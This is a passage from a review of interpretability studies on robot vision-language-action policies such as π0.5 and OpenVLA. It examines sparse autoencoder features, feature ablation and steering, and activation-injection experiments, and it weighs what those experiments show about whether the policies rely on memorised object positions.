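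Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the actions. OpenVLA chooses seven tokens in sequence for each action, and a small error can make it choose a token for the wrong range. Such errors accumulate over a run, as they do with surrogate models. The failed runs typically ended with the arm hardly moving. The camera image then stayed the same, so nothing prompted the policy to start moving again. π0.5 outputs continuous values, so a small error in the activations tends to cause only a small error in the movement.

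Grant and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They also found that OpenVLA stopped working when it ran on reconstructed activations at any layer but the last, whereas OpenVLA-OFT, a model of the same size that outputs continuous values, still succeeded 80% of the time on average. π0.5 also outputs continuous actions, but its success rate fell from 81% to 3% when they trained autoencoders on the average over its 50 movement tokens instead of on each token, even though the autoencoders explained over 95% of the variance. X-VLA did better with averaging, succeeding 80% of the time compared with 51% when the autoencoders were trained on each token. Researchers who want to explain a policy through autoencoder features therefore first need to check that the policy still works when it runs on them.

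### Switching features off

Jin and colleagues next set one feature at a time to zero. They subtracted only that feature's contribution from the original activations, so errors elsewhere in the reconstruction did not affect the results. They tested the features that changed most sharply at events, those most active over whole tasks, and features chosen at random from the rest. The table gives the average success rate after switching off a single feature.

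| Policy and layer | Unedited (%) | Event features (%) | Most active features (%) | Random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 images and text, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

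In OpenVLA, the event features mattered more than the most active ones, which suggests the method found something that selecting features by activity alone would miss. In the part of π0.5 that processes images and text, removing any one feature made little difference. In π0.5's action expert, removing nearly any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing tasks. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that each of these features controls a particular event.

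They also checked whether features selected for one task mattered more for that task than for others. In both OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, success dropped by nearly the same amount on that task as on others. The features therefore seem to be part of mechanisms that many tasks share. This makes them more relevant to a global explanation, but knowing that the robot needs a feature for almost everything does not help a reader predict the robot's next movement.

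Weaker edits were sometimes more informative. In two bowl-placing tasks, the researchers amplified individual features of the action expert by 50%. Amplifying one feature raised the bowl's highest point by an average of 6.1 cm and amplifying another raised it by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 50 trials. These two stood out among the six features tested for each task, and one came from the random group, so finding it had not required the ranking by events. On a real arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips, suppressing features in the last layer left the gripper farther from the correct colour, but Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour the arm approached.

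### General and memorised features

A feature might be active whenever the robot grasps something, or only in a few particular demonstrations. Swann and colleagues studied this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026). According to Jin and colleagues, Swann's group used statistics about when each feature was active to classify it as general or memorised, and compared its activity with video by hand to work out what it stood for. Grant and colleagues report that some of these features could be used to steer π0.5's choice of object on a real robot when the instruction was empty.

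Whether a feature is general or memorised matters for a global explanation because a general feature may help predict behaviour in new scenes, while a memorised one should matter only in scenes that resemble particular recordings. Activity statistics are not enough to tell them apart. If a robot drops an object in 2 of 100 episodes, a feature that helps it recover from drops will be active in only those two, so it may look memorised even though it would work for any dropped object. To find out, someone would have to create new drops and check whether the feature becomes active and helps the robot recover.

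In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) divide the general features into two kinds. *Reactive* features describe the present, such as whether the robot is lifting something, and *predictive* features carry information about what will happen next. The researchers labelled a sample of features by hand and trained a classifier on seven statistics, including the share of episodes in which a feature was active and how well its activity predicted later actions. They compared three ordinary vision-language-action models with four *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

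Predictive features were clearest in a model that predicts the future before choosing an action. Models that predict the future only during training had compressed this information, and a model that predicts the future and actions together had mixed it with other information. But a feature can predict an action without causing it, just as obstacles predicted when the clone that responded only to its dashboard light would brake.

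Policies with similar success rates behaved differently during the runs. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, succeeded 98.0% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time, but π0.5 moved objects it was not supposed to touch about 19 times as far on average. FastWAM, another world-action model, moved them as far as π0.5 did, so predicting the future does not always reduce this unintended movement.

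### Features with several dimensions

A gripper's position takes three numbers to describe, but a feature in a sparse autoencoder has only one. An autoencoder may therefore split a continuous movement among many features, each active over a small part of it, and someone must then work out that they belong together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses features that are small groups of numbers. Each group is active or inactive as a whole, and the values within it can represent, for example, the gripper's position.

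The study applied this method to the robot model MolmoAct2, using about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes. The setup was also meant to give ordinary sparse autoencoders a fair test, because Swann and colleagues had mostly averaged all the tokens together, and Jin and colleagues and Grant and colleagues had trained on much less data.

In the main comparison, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table and the instruction named one of them. The researchers looked for the smallest set of features that would redirect the predicted reach to the other object, then tested the same set on new scenes. They compared its effect with the effect of copying in all the activations at the chosen place in the policy.

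| Place of the edit | Three-number features needed | Share of the effect (%) | Ordinary features needed | Share of the effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8 | 3.50 | 81.9 |
| Image tokens | 20.40 | 84.6 | 36.25 | 97.3 |
| Token from which the model reads the action | 1.00 | 99.7 | 1.00 | 98.2 |

There were fewer grouped features, but each contains three numbers, so 20.40 of them amount to about 61 numbers, compared with 36.25 for the ordinary autoencoder. The grouped features may be easier to interpret, but they did not always make edits more compact or more effective. The test also measured predicted movements instead of completed runs.

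The same study also used a feature associated with recovering from failures to find the training examples behind that behaviour. It reports that leaving out less than 1.4% of the training tokens was enough to remove the behaviour. This method traces a behaviour to demonstrations and also describes what the influential ones have in common, which a ranked list of demonstrations does not do.

### Injecting one task's activations into another

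Editing one feature can show that it matters, but it can't easily show whether the policy is heading for an object or for the place where the object usually stands. In the demonstrations, the two coincide. Grant and colleagues tried to separate them by replacing whole layers of activations. They recorded a successful run of task A, then started task B, with its own scene and instruction, and at each time step t overwrote the activations H at chosen layers ℓ:

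$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

For π0.5, they did this in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert for all 50 movement tokens. They reasoned that the robot might look for a cup in the new scene if the recorded activations represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", but would repeat the path from task A if the activations represented a particular movement.

To decide which task the robot was following, they compared the direction of its action with the actions in normal runs of both tasks. The *cosine* of the angle between two actions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The difference

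$$\Delta_t = \cos\big(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{A}\big) - \cos\big(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{B}\big)$$

is positive if the action is closer to task A. The *override rate* is the share of cases with Δ above 0.05, after excluding near-ties between −0.05 and 0.05. Suppose that out of 100 steps, 30 clearly follow task A, 10 clearly follow task B and 60 are near-ties. The override rate is then 30/40 = 75%, although only 30 steps clearly followed task A. Grant and colleagues also report a version that keeps the near-ties and counts every positive Δ.

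| Policy | Episodes | Override rate (%) | Near-ties included (%) | Task B completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

Near-ties made up only 0.3% of π0.5's steps, so they hardly affect its result. They made up 60% of X-VLA's steps, so its 99.8% rate describes a minority of the robot's steps. GR00T's 6.7% comes from 180 episodes and is based on the gripper's velocity instead of the action. Only 5.6% of those cases were near-ties, so most of the drop from 57.0% must have other causes, probably the change of measure. An override rate for GR00T is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

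SmolVLA's 52.1% combines two kinds of injection. Injecting into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting into the part that processes images and text gave 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate. However, they could replace only part of each layer's contribution in SmolVLA and left the rest of the residual stream intact, while in π0.5 they replaced the whole stream. The gap between the two models may partly reflect this weaker intervention. (They also tried ACT, a small policy without language, but injection at the chosen point had no effect at all on its actions, so that test is uninformative.)

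### Controls and a real arm

To test whether any large disturbance could push a policy into some familiar movement, Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size as the recorded activations into the same layers of π0.5. Over 50 episodes, the robot's actions were closer to task A's half the time, as expected by chance, and it never completed task B. In a repetition with 200 episodes, its actions were closer to task A's 45.5% of the time. The recorded activations therefore have a specific effect beyond disrupting the policy.

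The researchers also compared the shapes of whole paths, allowing for differences in speed, because comparing single actions doesn't show whether the robot follows the same path. π0.5's path was closer to task A's in 87% of 338 episodes, but in only 46% of the 24 episodes with long tasks. The researchers attributed the lower figure to injected runs often ending early.

In another control, shuffling the recorded steps before injecting them lowered the override rate only from 100% to 87%. For three other versions of π0.5, the rate with shuffled steps was still 70% to 72%. A robot that receives the steps in the wrong order cannot be retracing the path, so a high override rate doesn't by itself demonstrate replay. The comparison of whole paths is better evidence.

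The team then fine-tuned π0.5 for seven tasks on a real UR10e robot arm, where it succeeded in 160 of 210 normal runs. They exchanged activations between a task that stacks blocks and one that puts a plush toy in a bowl. When the model was instructed to move the toy but given activations from the stacking task, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 runs. The reverse exchange worked in 18 of 26 runs. The arm never performed the other task in 49 runs without injected activations, and did so once in 48 runs with random vectors.

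Finally, they moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm from its original position. With injection, the arm closed its gripper and then released at the recorded position in all 50 runs. It picked up another block if one was there, and otherwise grasped at empty air.

### What replay shows about the policy left alone

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn *coordinate-bound motor programs* (movements tied to positions in the workspace), and that this explains why the policies fail when objects move. The injection results alone do not support a conclusion this strong, because the injection leaves the policy little opportunity to react.

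Layers 16 and 17 are the last two layers of π0.5's action expert. Overwriting their output for every movement token with recorded values leaves the network little to do except convert those values into motor commands, so the current camera image can have almost no influence on the result. On the real arm, the team also reused the random noise from which flow matching starts, so the calculation should give nearly the same commands as in the recording. If the arm then repeats the recorded movement, this doesn't show that the policy normally ignores the camera image. Similarly, a car that replays the steering commands from an earlier trip will repeat its turns even if a street has since closed, whether or not its driver pays attention to closed streets.

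The simulated runs also can't easily show whether the network represents absolute positions or only repeats movements. π0.5's actions in these runs are small displacements, so the same sequence from the same starting point ends in the same place either way. Grant and colleagues acknowledge the related possibility that the movements are tied to positions relative to the scene, which they could test by shifting the whole scene.

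They report that halving the strength of the injection gives the same result, but this does not answer the objection, because the recorded movement still has the larger share. They mixed recorded and live activations equally in both layers. The stream is therefore half recorded when it leaves layer 16 and about three-quarters recorded after the second mixing, if we ignore what layer 17 itself adds.

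In the control without injection, the arm went to the object's new position when the object on the real table had moved. This is the most direct evidence that the unmodified policy used what the camera showed, at least for this task and distance. The 50 injected runs establish that the last layers contain a finished movement. An object-based account of those layers would instead have predicted an instruction to find the block wherever it is.

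Other evidence suggests that unmodified policies depend heavily on positions. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, in which moving the objects reduced π0.5's success rates from 92–98% to 8–38%, while OpenVLA and π0 failed completely. They also found that, on one task, π0.5 failed in 25 consecutive layouts but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring series. A policy that replays positions would fail like this, but so might one that sees the new position and moves badly towards it. Success rates don't distinguish the two, but recording where the gripper closes in each failed run, without any injection, would.

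### How much of a policy these findings describe

As a global explanation, "the robot goes to where the object stood in the demonstrations" is short, needs no reward and covers many tasks, but it has exceptions. π0.5 still completed some tasks after the objects moved, and the real arm followed its object. An analyst could use the rule to predict that the gripper will close where it did in the most similar recorded scene, but the injection experiments don't show in which scenes that prediction would fail.

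Another candidate for a general rule, from Grant and colleagues, is that policies tolerate a missing instruction better when the scene makes the task obvious. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time on tasks of that kind and 5.8% of the time when one scene allowed several goals. When told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Every model tested on both kinds of task coped better without an instruction when the goal was obvious, but models differed in how much they needed one. On the tasks with obvious goals, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction, while SmolVLA never succeeded without it. Yet SmolVLA still succeeded 82% of the time without an instruction on the easy tasks of another benchmark, for which it had been fine-tuned separately. The rule can therefore help predict which tasks will suffer more, but not whether a particular robot will still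 work.

One experiment came closer to finding something like a goal inside a cloned policy, π0.5. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single vector to an early layer of the part of the model that processes images and text. They calculated the vector from the difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler. With the vector added, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random vector and 139 with the real instruction.

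This vector picks out a task, much as naming the goal cell does in the grid. But a reader can plan the route from the goal cell, while the vector has an effect only because the rest of the network can already perform the task. It came from runs of the same task in the same scene, so the experiment does not show whether it would lead to sensible behaviour elsewhere. A single vector also had no effect on SmolVLA, which needed a separate change for each word position, and none of the edits tried on OpenVLA-OFT worked.

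Grant and colleagues draw a practical rule from their injections into models with separate parts. If a robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the problem is probably in the action expert; if it never commits to a movement, the problem is probably in the part that processes images and text. An engineer could use this rule to decide where to look after a failure, but not to predict which of the two failures will happen or in which scene.
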